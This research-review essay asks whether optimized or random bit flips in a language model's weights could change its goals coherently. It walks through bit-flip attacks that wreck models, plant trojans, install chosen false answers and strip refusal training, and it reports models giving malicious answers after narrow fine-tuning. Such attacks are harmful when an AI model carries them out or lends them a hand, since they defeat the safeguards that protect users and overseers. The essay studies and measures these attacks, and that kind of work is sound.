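# Optimized and random weight changes as evidence on how rarely an AI's goals change coherently

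## What is being compared, and what would count as a coherent change of goal?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and computers store each one as a short row of binary digits, or bits. Security researchers have found that changing a handful of these bits can make a model misbehave in a way they chose in advance, if they first search for the right bits to change. Changing the same number of bits at random almost never does this. It usually has no visible effect, and occasionally it breaks the model.

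A bit flip changes one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An optimized change is a weight change that someone found by searching for one that produces a specified behavior. A random change happens without regard to its effect, as when a memory chip makes an error or an experimenter adds noise. The difference between the two raises the question of how likely random change alone is to turn a capable model into one that coherently pursues a different goal.

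Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of the gap between optimized and random changes. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) searched three language models for bit flips that would make them answer two questions falsely, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. Between 3 and 14 flips were enough, and the altered models still solved 65 to 85 percent of the problems on a standard grade-school math test. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per trial in three somewhat smaller models and tested them on thirteen tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points on any task.

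These numbers measure different things. Guo and colleagues counted how many flips it took before a particular false answer appeared, while Huang and colleagues counted right answers. A model that had become slightly more willing to help with a burglary could therefore have scored the same on Huang and colleagues' tests.

### How a computer stores a weight

Many language models keep their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and seven give the mantissa, the digits of the number. It is scientific notation in base two:

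value = ± (1 + m/128) × 2^(e − 127)

Here e is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out and m the one that the mantissa bits spell out. (The format reserves e = 0 for zero and very tiny numbers, and e = 255 for infinity and for results that are not numbers at all.)

Take a weight of 0.0234375. It equals 1.5 × 2^−6, so e is 121, or 01111001 in binary, and m is 64, or 1000000. Flipping one bit then gives:

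| Bit flipped | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0235596 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0117188 |
| Sign bit | −0.0234375 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 1.3 × 10^−21 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 8 × 10^36 |

Flipping the lowest bit of the mantissa changes the weight by half a percent. Flipping a bit near the top of the exponent shrinks the weight almost to zero, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into a number with 37 digits, which swamps everything the model computes from it. If every bit is equally likely to flip, seven flips in sixteen land in the mantissa, where they change the weight by at most half its size, and one in sixteen hits the highest exponent bit.

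The effect of a flip depends heavily on the number format. Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, and the same flip at the top of the exponent would turn 0.0234375 into 1,536, which is still far too big but far below 10^36. Huang and colleagues tested flips at different bit positions in float16, in the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs rather than in its weights. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a flip in the highest exponent bit cut one model's accuracy to about 63 percent, while flips in every other position left it at 80 percent or more.

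Bit flips cause smaller changes still in eight-bit integers, or INT8. The computer stores a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a shared scale factor. With a scale of 0.001, our weight is stored as 23, which stands for 0.023. Flipping the lowest bit gives 22, or 0.022, and flipping the highest gives −105, or −0.105. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) also describes large jumps in sign or magnitude from flipping the top bit and marginal changes from flipping the bottom one. Flipping bits in the stored integer cannot push the weight outside the range that the format allows.

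Guo and colleagues ruled out any flip that would carry a weight beyond the smallest or largest value already present in its layer (one of the stages through which the network passes its input), because huge values tend to crash or wreck the model. The flips they used worked because of their location, and they changed weights by amounts the network could tolerate.

### Three tests for a change of goal

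A model's goal has changed coherently if the model keeps its abilities but uses them consistently, across situations, for a different end. Each part of this definition excludes something easily mistaken for a new goal.

The requirement that abilities survive comes from research on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal during training even though its feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, avoiding obstacles as well as before while accumulating penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues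 count the skilled following as pursuit of a wrong goal and the getting stuck as a plain failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already made this distinction, using the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place.

It is somewhat unclear what it means for a network to have an ability. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little extra training brings out good performance quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. By that standard, a changed model may score badly on a test and still have the ability.

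Consistency separates a new goal from a new kind of unreliability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models at least thirty times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. The share of error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are all scatter. In tests of models from 2025, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. So even an undamaged model makes errors that don't serve a consistent goal, and anyone who suspects that a weight change has altered a model's goals would have to compare its errors before and after the change.

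The situations have to vary too, because a model that always names the wrong mountain would look perfectly coherent when asked the same question repeatedly. Its error on that question is all bias. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way to a goal square on a grid, then reflected the grid, rotated it, transposed it, and swapped start and finish. Each version was exactly as hard as the original, and the model's performance did not change significantly on any measure. The model was less consistent when there were decoys. When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess such systems, reproduces a rating scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that treats consistency as a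 matter of degree, with a 3 for holding a goal through distractions and a 4 for holding it across different contexts.

In the grid experiment, the prompt specified the goal, as it usually does with language models. A change of goal in the weights would have to appear in the model's behavior under many different prompts, including those that specify a different goal.

The hardest part of the definition is the goal that the behavior serves. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how long AI systems could preserve a set of values, defines optimizing for a goal as systematically picking actions that are good at achieving it, with only accidental lapses. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a more formal version by MacDermott and colleagues, in which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well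 by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. Neither definition requires finding a representation of the goal inside the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not think this can be measured objectively. A mouse wandering aimlessly in a maze without cheese looks the same as one searching for cheese. If the maze does contain cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse is after that piece, any piece, or just an end to hunger. Repeated failure at a task is also ambiguous, because the agent may be indifferent to the task or bad at it. Everitt and colleagues, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss, address this ambiguity by first measuring what an agent can do and then how far it uses those abilities for the task.

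These objections rule out a sharp yes or no, but we can still ask whether the proposed new goal predicts the changed model's behavior in new situations better than the old goal does, and better than the hypothesis that the model has merely lost something. The last comparison matters most for bit flips, because what a model loses is often a restraint, such as its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model that no longer refuses will help one user with malware and the next with a birthday poem, so it is still serving its users' goals.

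### Five kinds of outcome

With those tests in hand, the possible results of a weight change sort into five kinds.

| Outcome | Abilities kept? | New behavior consistent across situations? | Serves a new end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | Yes | There is none | No |
| Breakdown | No | No | No |
| Loss of a restraint | Yes | Yes, wherever the restraint used to apply | No |
| One planted response | Mostly | No, only on the chosen input | No |
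| Coherent goal change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When random flips visibly harm a model, it breaks down. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips made a small language model catastrophically bad at predicting text in 26 of 500 trials, while most of the other trials left it close to normal. Planted responses include the false answers that Guo and colleagues installed and the usual trojan, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

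The sorting is imperfect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The retrained model gave malicious or bizarre answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom or an annoying husband, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, and those models complied without showing the same broad malice. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests, despite their malicious answers elsewhere.

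So a loss of restraint and a broad turn for the worse can occur separately. The insecure-code models had acquired a disposition, a general way of behaving that shows across many kinds of input. This falls short of a coherent goal change, since Betley and colleagues call the behavior "non-goal-directed" and four in five answers were unaffected. But it is still much closer to one than a false answer about a mountain is.

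### Why the question arises, and three readings of the gap

Mutations in living things are copying errors. Most do nothing or do harm, but a few change how the organism behaves and leave it working, and those can spread. If people or other machines copy AI systems many times over long periods, errors in the weights might have similar effects. Forethought considers this possibility when asking whether AI systems could keep the same values for millions of years, though it expects error correction to remove nearly all such errors. It also distinguishes errors that make a system malfunction at once, and so get noticed, from a "surreptitious mutation" that seldom matters. A coherent goal change would be troubling because the copy would keep its skills and go on working toward a different goal, which would be harder to notice than a malfunction.

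The gap between the effects of optimized and random flips in an AI's weights looks like evidence on how often its goals would change coherently, and people can interpret that gap in at least three ways.

The most direct reading is that coherent goal change is rare. If random flips almost never produce even one chosen false answer, they should even more rarely redirect everything a model does while leaving its abilities intact.

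The optimized attacks can also be read as evidence that an altered model can be very close to the original. A model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16 contains about 130 billion bits, and Guo and colleagues planted both false answers in a model of that size by flipping three of them. A model with different goals may also be only a few bits away. Such changes could still be rare, because a change that takes only three flips is very hard to hit by accident if few sets of three produce it.

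A more skeptical view is that the experiments are not evidence about goals. They measure accuracy, refusals and particular answers, and Arghal and colleagues point out that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. If this view is right, a random flip in the existing data could have changed a model's goals and still been scored as a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A successful optimized attack would be evidence only that an answer had changed.

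## What can a few optimized weight changes do?

The experiments with optimized changes differ mainly in their aims. Some experimenters tried to make a network stop working. Others tried to make it mislabel pictures that carry a certain mark, give a false answer, or comply with requests it would normally refuse. None looked for flips that would give a model a new goal, so their results are only indirect evidence about goals.

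The searches work in broadly the same way. The experimenter chooses a score that improves as the model gets closer to the wanted behavior, tries promising weight changes, and keeps the one that improves the score most. The experimenter then usually repeats the search from the altered model, because a flip that helps by itself can stop helping once another is in place. The flips that together produce the behavior form a working set. If the model has to stay useful, the experimenter also scores it on ordinary inputs and discards changes that make this second score much worse.

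### Collapse

Flipping a few well-chosen bits can wreck a network. In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan attacked ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, the same as guessing. When Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 bits at random, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent.

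Language models were no more robust. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), who later planted false answers about presidents and mountains, tried in *SBFA* to break seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With the weights in bfloat16, a single bit flip reduced each model's score to zero on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and SST-2, a test of whether a film review is favorable. These are the attack's best results from three runs, each scored on 100 questions. As in *TFL*, the search excluded flips that would push a weight outside its layer's existing range.

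Of the 100 candidate bit flips that the search ranked highest, between 7 and 62 could each push a model below chance on its own. We can infer little from these counts about how common such bits are overall, since the 100 came from the top of a ranking of billions. Eight-bit weights were somewhat harder to attack, but one flip was still enough in 11 of 14 tests.

A poor search can use far more flips and do little damage. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that considered only sign bits. After 500 flips, a model with 1.8 billion weights still scored 94 percent on the film reviews. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that a better search, the evolutionary method GenBFA, needed three flips to cut an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's score from 67.3 percent to zero.

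Guessing on a test with four options would earn 25 percent, so a score of zero is strange. The scoring probably accepted only exact matches, so text that named none of the options earned nothing. A model could also score zero by working out the right answer and then avoiding it, which would look a lot like a new goal, but this is less likely. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues describe the typical output after such attacks as nonsensical or obviously corrupted. The flips they had found with MMLU also reduced both models they checked to zero on grade-school math. These models had broken down, so they fail the first of the three tests for a coherent goal change, which is that abilities survive.

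### Trojans in image classifiers

A trojan has to leave the network working, because its point is that nobody notices anything until the trigger appears. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, planted one in a ResNet-18 that sorted small pictures into ten categories. They first designed a patch that strongly activates the parts of the network favoring one category. Then they adjusted a few weights to reduce the sum of two errors:

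total error = error on ordinary pictures with their true labels + error on patched pictures with the chosen label

With 84 of its 88 million bits flipped, the network put 92 percent of the patched test pictures in the chosen category. Before the attack, it had classified 91.9 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. That accuracy fell slightly for every choice of category, to 91.68 percent in the best case.

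Later attacks needed only one bit flip. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted trojans this way in networks with full-precision weights. Their paper, which the security site CISO2CISO quotes, reports an average success rate of 99.6 percent across four image datasets and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes a one-flip trojan for networks with low-precision weights.

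These success rates measure the patch and the flips together, and the patch alone can account for much of the success. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured success with and without the flips in *ROBBIN*. Their trojans took 70 to 434 flips in 8-bit versions of two classifiers and succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90.7 to 85.4 percent in ResNet-20 and from 93.6 to 91.4 percent in the other network. But in ResNet-20, the patch alone sent 62 percent of pictures to the chosen category, and the flips raised that to 95 percent. In a 32-bit version of ResNet-20, the flips raised it from 49 to 90 percent. When the researchers assigned the flips at random as a control, success never passed 50 percent unless accuracy suffered, so random flips seem to have added little or nothing to the patch's effect.

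Roy and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' one-flip trojan with unplanned flips elsewhere in the weights. The larger classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 93 percent to between 53 and 75 percent, depending on which other bits flipped. The trojan still worked on 70 to 86 percent of patched pictures. So in this case, the unplanned flips damaged the planted response less than the network's ordinary abilities.

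Experimenters can also write trojans into weights by hand. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited a trained network directly instead of retraining it on doctored data, and reached success rates above 96 percent on four datasets. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, for certain simple networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a trojan in the random numbers that training starts from, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. The trainer chooses these numbers to look random, so the proof gives no reason to think that truly random numbers would often produce a trojan.

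Most of these trojans pass the first test, since the networks kept nearly all their accuracy. Like other planted responses, they fail the second. The third hardly applies, because a classifier only picks labels, which leaves little room for pursuing anything.

### Chosen false answers in language models

An attack can also change the output for one particular input without a trigger. Wang and colleagues report that this takes fewer than eight flips on average in image classifiers. The false answers about the first president and the highest mountain are the equivalent in language models.

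The less plausible a false answer is to the model, the more flips it takes. Guo and colleagues needed one flip to make Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question, took eight. For another question, Mount Chimborazo, a real mountain, took three flips, and the invented "Mount Anon" took 14. Planting both "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" at once took 32.

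The search started from very different places in these cases. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of the false name, so we can convert it back:

probability = e^(−score)

Harrison started at a score of 7.50, or roughly 1 chance in 1,800 for each piece of the name. Sakiko started at 15.39, or about 1 in 5 million. Starting probability and the number of flips needed are only loosely related, since Chimborazo started at about 1 in 50 but needed more flips than Harrison. But in both pairs, the answer that started out more probable needed fewer flips.

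The side effects were larger than one would guess from the math scores. *TFL* gives no scores for the unaltered models, but it reports how the same three models did after flips that another group's method had selected to remove refusals. In 8-bit form, the models answered 61 to 71 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly after those flips, but only 36 to 52 percent after the flips that planted the two false answers. Each model's score was lower by about 20 points or more. Planting two false facts probably made the models lose many true ones, even though they could still do arithmetic.

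Guo and colleagues designed the search to keep the falsehood narrow. For each target question, they added two similar questions whose answers were supposed to stay the same, and they counted changes to those answers as errors. The narrow result therefore doesn't show how far a false belief would spread without this constraint.

### Loss of refusal

The flips that come closest to changing a model's general behavior are those that stop it refusing harmful requests. In *PRISONBREAK*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) searched for such flips in ten language models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They tested each model on 159 requests for help with things like harassment and crime, and used an automated judge to decide whether each reply was harmful. On average, 5 to 25 flips raised the share of harmful replies from 9 to 89.6 percent, while accuracy on a set of standard tests fell by only 2.3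 points.

For comparison, Coalson and colleagues ran a simpler search that had no check on ability and scored candidates by a cruder target. Here are four of the ten models, with the average over all of them:

| Model | Flips, full search | Harmful replies | Change in accuracy (points) | Harmful replies, simpler search | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (v1.3) | 5 | 94% | −1.3 | 77% | −11.0 |
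| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 87% | −1.9 | 38% | −17.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 87% | +0.1 | 89% | −12.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 | 98% | −2.6 | 46% | −40.0 |
| Average of ten | 18 | 90% | −2.3 | 67% | −15.5 |

Larger models were no better protected, and the 70-billion-weight model ended up the most compliant of all. More elaborate safety training helped a little. The Vicuna models, which had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, needed 5 to 20 flips, while models with further training on human preferences needed 13 to 25. When the search was limited to a small fraction of the bits, five of the models still gave harmful replies to 69 to 91 percent of requests.

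The flips worked together. In Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.3 percent to 62.9 percent over the first ten flips, with a sudden jump at the sixth, and reached 86.8 percent after all 25. A rival method that edits between 0.7 and 23 billion weights got harmful replies to 80 percent of requests and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Coalson and colleagues suggest that it did less damage than the flips because it could make small changes to many weights, whereas a handful of flips must change a few weights a lot.

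They also measured a pattern of activity that normally precedes a refusal in one of the altered models, and found it nearly as strong as before. Apparently the network still classified the request as one to refuse but answered anyway, perhaps because the flips had strengthened whatever makes it respond.

This result does well on the first two tests, since the models kept their abilities and the new behavior appeared across many kinds of harmful request without any trigger. It falls short on the third because all 159 prompts asked for something harmful, so a model that had acquired a goal of causing harm would have scored the same as one that simply followed instructions. The flips probably only removed a restraint, which is the simpler explanation and fits the other evidence. On everyday requests, the activity inside an altered model largely overlapped with that of the original, and scores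 on standard benchmarks barely changed. Betley and colleagues also found that models they had trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests without showing broader malice.

### Keeping the model capable

The gap between the two searches in the table, 2.3 points of accuracy lost against 15.5, overstates the effect of the ability check, because the simpler search differed in other ways too. It rewarded a model for opening its reply with something like "Sure, here is", while the full search rewarded whole harmful answers and gave extra weight to the opening words. With the simpler target, some altered models just repeated the word "sure". The judge often counted such replies as harmful, presumably because they contained no refusal, so the simpler search's success rate is probably too high as well.

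Coalson and colleagues also varied only the strictness of the check. Loosening it a thousandfold in Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy from 52.9 to 50.3 percent, far less than the 17-point drop the simpler search caused in the same model. Much of the damage from the simpler search must have come from its cruder target, or from having no check at all rather than a loose one.

*TFL* contains a cleaner experiment. Guo and colleagues planted their false answers with and without the ability check and changed nothing else. When the search could use every layer of the model, the scores on grade-school math came out as follows:

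| Model | Planted answers | With ability check | Without ability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 85% (4 flips) | 74% (3 flips) |
| Qwen3-8B | Absurd | 78% (21 flips) | 0% (gave up after 50) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Plausible | 62% (9 flips) | 4% (gave up after 50) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plausible | 0% (4 flips) | 0% (9 flips) |

In two of the four cases, leaving out the check ruined the model and the attack failed as well. The search chose drastic flips early on, and after that no further flip could get a sensible false answer out of the wreckage. Qwen3-8B with plausible answers hardly needed the check, which makes sense if so few flips were enough. Llama 3.1 8B lost its math entirely even with the check in place. That check measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a model can presumably hold on to those while losing the ability to write out a calculation.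 (When the search could touch only the model's last layer, the same model kept a math score of 65 percent.)

The searches therefore needed a separate objective for keeping the model capable. A flip strong enough to redirect what a model produces is often strong enough to ruin its abilities, and a search that scores only the wanted behavior does not select for less damaging flips. A search for a coherent goal change would presumably also need two scores, one for the new goal and one for the old abilities. The second score would have to cover a wide range of abilities, given what happened to Llama 3.1 8B.

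### Did one flip make a model call for human extermination?

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit made a language model reply that humans should be exterminated. This would be some evidence of a new goal if a capable model had said it in answer to unrelated questions and consistently maintained it.

The altered model was responding to a prompt, given in the paper's appendix, that asked it to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. The unaltered model's reply rambled about extinct species and raised the possibility that the user had science fiction in mind. The altered model listed reasons, including the claim that humans were the earliest form of life on Earth. The abstract nevertheless presents this reply as a response to "ordinary user queries".

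The model also seems to have lost its abilities, judging by the group averages. Yan and colleagues used a search to select 15 bits, five meant to cause harmful content, five to weaken reasoning and five to cause factual errors, and compared them with 15 random bits. In the harmful-content group, 91.2 percent of the samples got past the model's safety training, but average accuracy was 0.052, against 0.573 for the random bits.

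The method helps explain why. It ranked bits partly by how much a flip changed the model's output overall, which favors destructive flips. The ranking included a term for seeming normal on everyday inputs but none for accuracy. A panel of software agents debated the replies and judged whether they were harmful. Coalson and colleagues found that their own automated judge tended to classify broken output as harmful, and a similar error by the panel could have inflated the 91.2 percent figure.

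It is not even clear how many bits were flipped. The paper attributes these effects to single flips, but its description of the setup says that each group underwent "500-bit flip units", repeated five times, without explaining the phrase. The control group's results make the larger number plausible. The abstract gives an accuracy of 73.5 percent for a model before an attack, so if the models are comparable, the random flips lowered accuracy by about 16 points. That is a lot for one random flip, since single random flips in Huang and colleagues' experiments lowered scores by at most about 5 points on any task. Elsewhere in the paper, a model with 7 billion weights scores 0.407 after 500 flips, which is at least the same kind of damage. If the control group really had hundreds of flips, the harmful-content group may have had them too. The paper also has smaller errors, such as a figure that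 the text gives for the output layer but the table gives for a different part of the network.

The harmful-content group fails the first of the three tests. We can't judge the second, because the paper shows only one harmful exchange in full. The group fails the third, as the models that stopped refusing did, because the reply served the request. The model most likely broke down and lost its restraint as a result.

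A better test would have left extermination out of the prompts. It would have asked the altered model for a travel plan, code and medical advice, then checked whether the answers were still competent and whether they shared a purpose that the user had not supplied.

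## What do random weight changes do to a model's abilities and restraints?

A random weight change isn't aimed at any particular behavior, so experimenters can only make many such changes and observe the effects. Most experimenters have looked at test scores, so we know far more about how random changes affect abilities than about their other effects.

### Abilities

Huang and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and in the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. The 5-point average loss mentioned earlier came from flipping weight bits during a programming test. On the nine multiple-choice tasks, weight flips never lowered scores by more than 2 points on average. A wrong weight stays wrong for as long as the model is writing, so the error has more chances to affect a long answer than a one-letter one.

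An average loss of 2 points could mean that every flip does slight harm, or that a few flips are disastrous and the rest do nothing. The results favor the second explanation. In the yes-or-no test described earlier, always flipping the highest exponent bit of an activation took one model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 84.0 to 62.8 percent. One bit in sixteen is a highest exponent bit. If those bits did all the harm, flipping bits at random should cost on average

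(84.0 − 62.8) / 16 = 1.3 points

For random flips at the same stage of the computation, Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.3 points.

Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight. Across all thirteen tasks, Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5 percent unaltered, 64.0 percent with one bit flipped and 61.9 percent with two. Two flips are twice as likely as one to hit the highest exponent bit, and that alone would double the drop from about 1.6 to 3.1 points. The actual drop was 3.6 points, so the second flip did only slightly more harm than the first. They did not test flips spread over several weights.

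*Rotated Robustness* covers the case of very many flips. Its measure was perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model did as badly as if it had guessed at random among 100 equally likely continuations. The model was OPT-125M, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers, and each trial flipped about 3 in every 10,000 of the eligible bits, or roughly 200,000 bits. Even so, perplexity passed 100 in only 26 of the 500 trials, the collapses mentioned earlier, and the highest value was 6,442.

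The researchers then replayed smaller and smaller groups of flips from some of the ruined models and found single flips that could cause a collapse alone. Each bit had a 0.03 percent chance of flipping, and 5.2 percent of trials ended in collapse. If a single flip caused each collapse, the model would have about 180 such bits among some 680 million, or one in 4 million.

Larger models also tolerate many random flips, if the flips only change the signs of weights. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, compared random sign flips with chosen ones in the first five blocks of three language models. (A block is one of the repeated units that such a model consists of.) They scored the models on 50 math problems:

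| Model | Unaltered | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 0% (2 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | 4% (28 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 0% (17 flips) |

The test had only 50 problems, so the losses from random flips amount to four, three and one extra wrong answers. Many image classifiers kept their accuracy after as many as 100,000 random sign flips, but sixteen others lost at least half of theirs.

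In Qwen3-30B-A3B, flipping one exponent bit was enough to cut accuracy from 78 to 6 percent. Galil and colleagues chose the weight at random but always flipped its highest exponent bit. That flip makes almost any weight enormous, so it hardly matters which weight is hit. If the same held throughout a model stored in bfloat16, as many as one in sixteen random bit flips would ruin it, compared with one in 4 million for the 8-bit OPT-125M. The share of ruinous flips therefore depends mostly on the number format and is weak evidence of how close a model is to behaving differently.

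### Why most flips do nothing and a few are ruinous

A layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results. Changing one weight therefore changes an output by

change in output = input × change in weight

The effect of a bit flip depends on how far it moves the weight and on the input that the weight multiplies, and both vary widely. The number format determines how far a flip can move a weight. The input depends on where the weight is, and language models tend to have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, the single flips that caused collapses all affected weights that multiply the same activation, number 706 in its layer. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbors mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error therefore did about thirty times as much damage in a weight that multiplies activation 706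 as in one that multiplies a neighboring activation.

An error's effect also depends on the computation that follows it. Most layers rescale their inputs to a standard size and add their own contribution to a running total, which dilutes small errors. Huang and colleagues saw this when they flipped the same activation bit in different blocks of Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy on a science test stayed between 81.3 and 82.2 percent for the first 29 blocks and fell to about 80.3 percent for the last three, where little computation remained to dilute the error. Dilution does not help when the error is enormous. Galil and colleagues found that flipping a chosen exponent bit turned Qwen3-30B-A3B's output to gibberish from the first words, although the model used the damaged part for only 4 percent of the text, because the corrupted numbers spread through other parts of the model.

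A typical flip changes the output too little to alter any word, while a ruinous one disrupts all of it. Some flips could have effects between these extremes, but the failures that researchers have studied closely seldom resemble purposeful behavior. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested single flips that five search methods had ranked as the most damaging. With the most destructive method, 53 of the 64 top-ranked flips made Llama 2 7B begin its answers to more than half of the questions in the same way, often with a line break. Galil and colleagues likewise show a damaged model writing "I am a student" over and over. These flips were chosen rather than random, but a random flip of the same bits would have the same effect.

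### Refusal and random activations

Random noise can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) pushed a model's activations in a random direction while it read and answered harmful requests. In the first version of the paper, this raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0 percent to between 2 and 27 percent, depending on the model and the request. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a lower range of 1 to 13 percent.

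Korznikov and colleagues told their automated judge to count incoherent answers as safe, so these answers were not gibberish mistaken for compliance. The scoring may understate how often refusal failed, because a model could have lost both its refusals and its ability to write coherently. Stronger pushes did not always increase compliance, since very strong ones made the output incoherent.

It would be a mistake to read 1 to 13 percent as the chance that a random weight change removes refusal. The pushes were huge, between 0.75 and 2 times the usual size of the activations themselves. They were also constant, while the effect of weight noise depends on the input. If a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, then noise E in the weights and a push v in the activations give:

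weight noise: (W + E)x = Wx + Ex

activation push: Wx + v

Weight noise causes a disturbance, Ex, that varies with the text, so it may push toward compliance at one word and away from it at another. The vector v pushes the same way at almost every word, which is close to adding a constant term to the layer. Random bit flips would rarely produce such a specific change at that size.

The experiment shows that a model can lose a restraint without anyone trying to remove it, since some random directions weaken refusal but leave the model able to write a usable answer. The next question is whether ordinary weight noise has the same effect.

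### Refusal and random weights

Small random weight changes mostly don't affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on four chat models. They moved all of a model's weights in steps along a random direction, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, until the change was half as large as the weights themselves. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests. The models refused about as reliably as before when the changes were small, but beyond a certain distance, a little more change made refusal fail almost completely. They called the region where refusal holds a "safety basin".

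The sudden drop is partly due to scoring. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would have counted as complying. This is the reverse of Korznikov and colleagues' rule. The phrase detector also made the opposite error, counting a model without safety training as refusing when it was only repeating its instructions. However, Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently when compliance was high, so nonsense is probably not the whole explanation.

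The instructions a model receives affect how much noise in its weights its refusals can withstand. Peng and colleagues scored models by averaging the safety margin over the noise levels they tried, with 100 as the best score. Mistral 7B (v0.1) scored 74 with its default instructions and 21 without them.

Random weight changes sometimes made models safer. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, are tuned to get past a particular model's refusals. Of the six jailbreaks that Peng and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B, four worked on the original model, but some versions of the model with slightly altered weights resisted the jailbreaks much better. A jailbreak tuned to one set of weights can stop working when those weights change slightly.

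Newer tests also found that refusal survives small random changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested refusal, math, coding and general knowledge in several models. As they added more noise to Qwen2.5-7B's weights, its scores stayed flat and then collapsed. Its refusal score was still perfect at a noise level of 0.001, and its math score had not changed at 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 88 percent to 80 at 0.003, 45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

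Chen and colleagues also sampled many random directions and concluded, with 99 percent confidence, that over 90 percent of them left the refusal score exactly the same. It is unclear how much noise this result covers, because the paper gives the level as 0.01 in one place and as a range up to 0.003 in another. The 0.01 figure is hard to reconcile with the coding score, which had already reached zero at 0.006. When asked for help with hacking a government database, the altered models refused in varied wording rather than repeating the original model's, and one also offered to help with something else.

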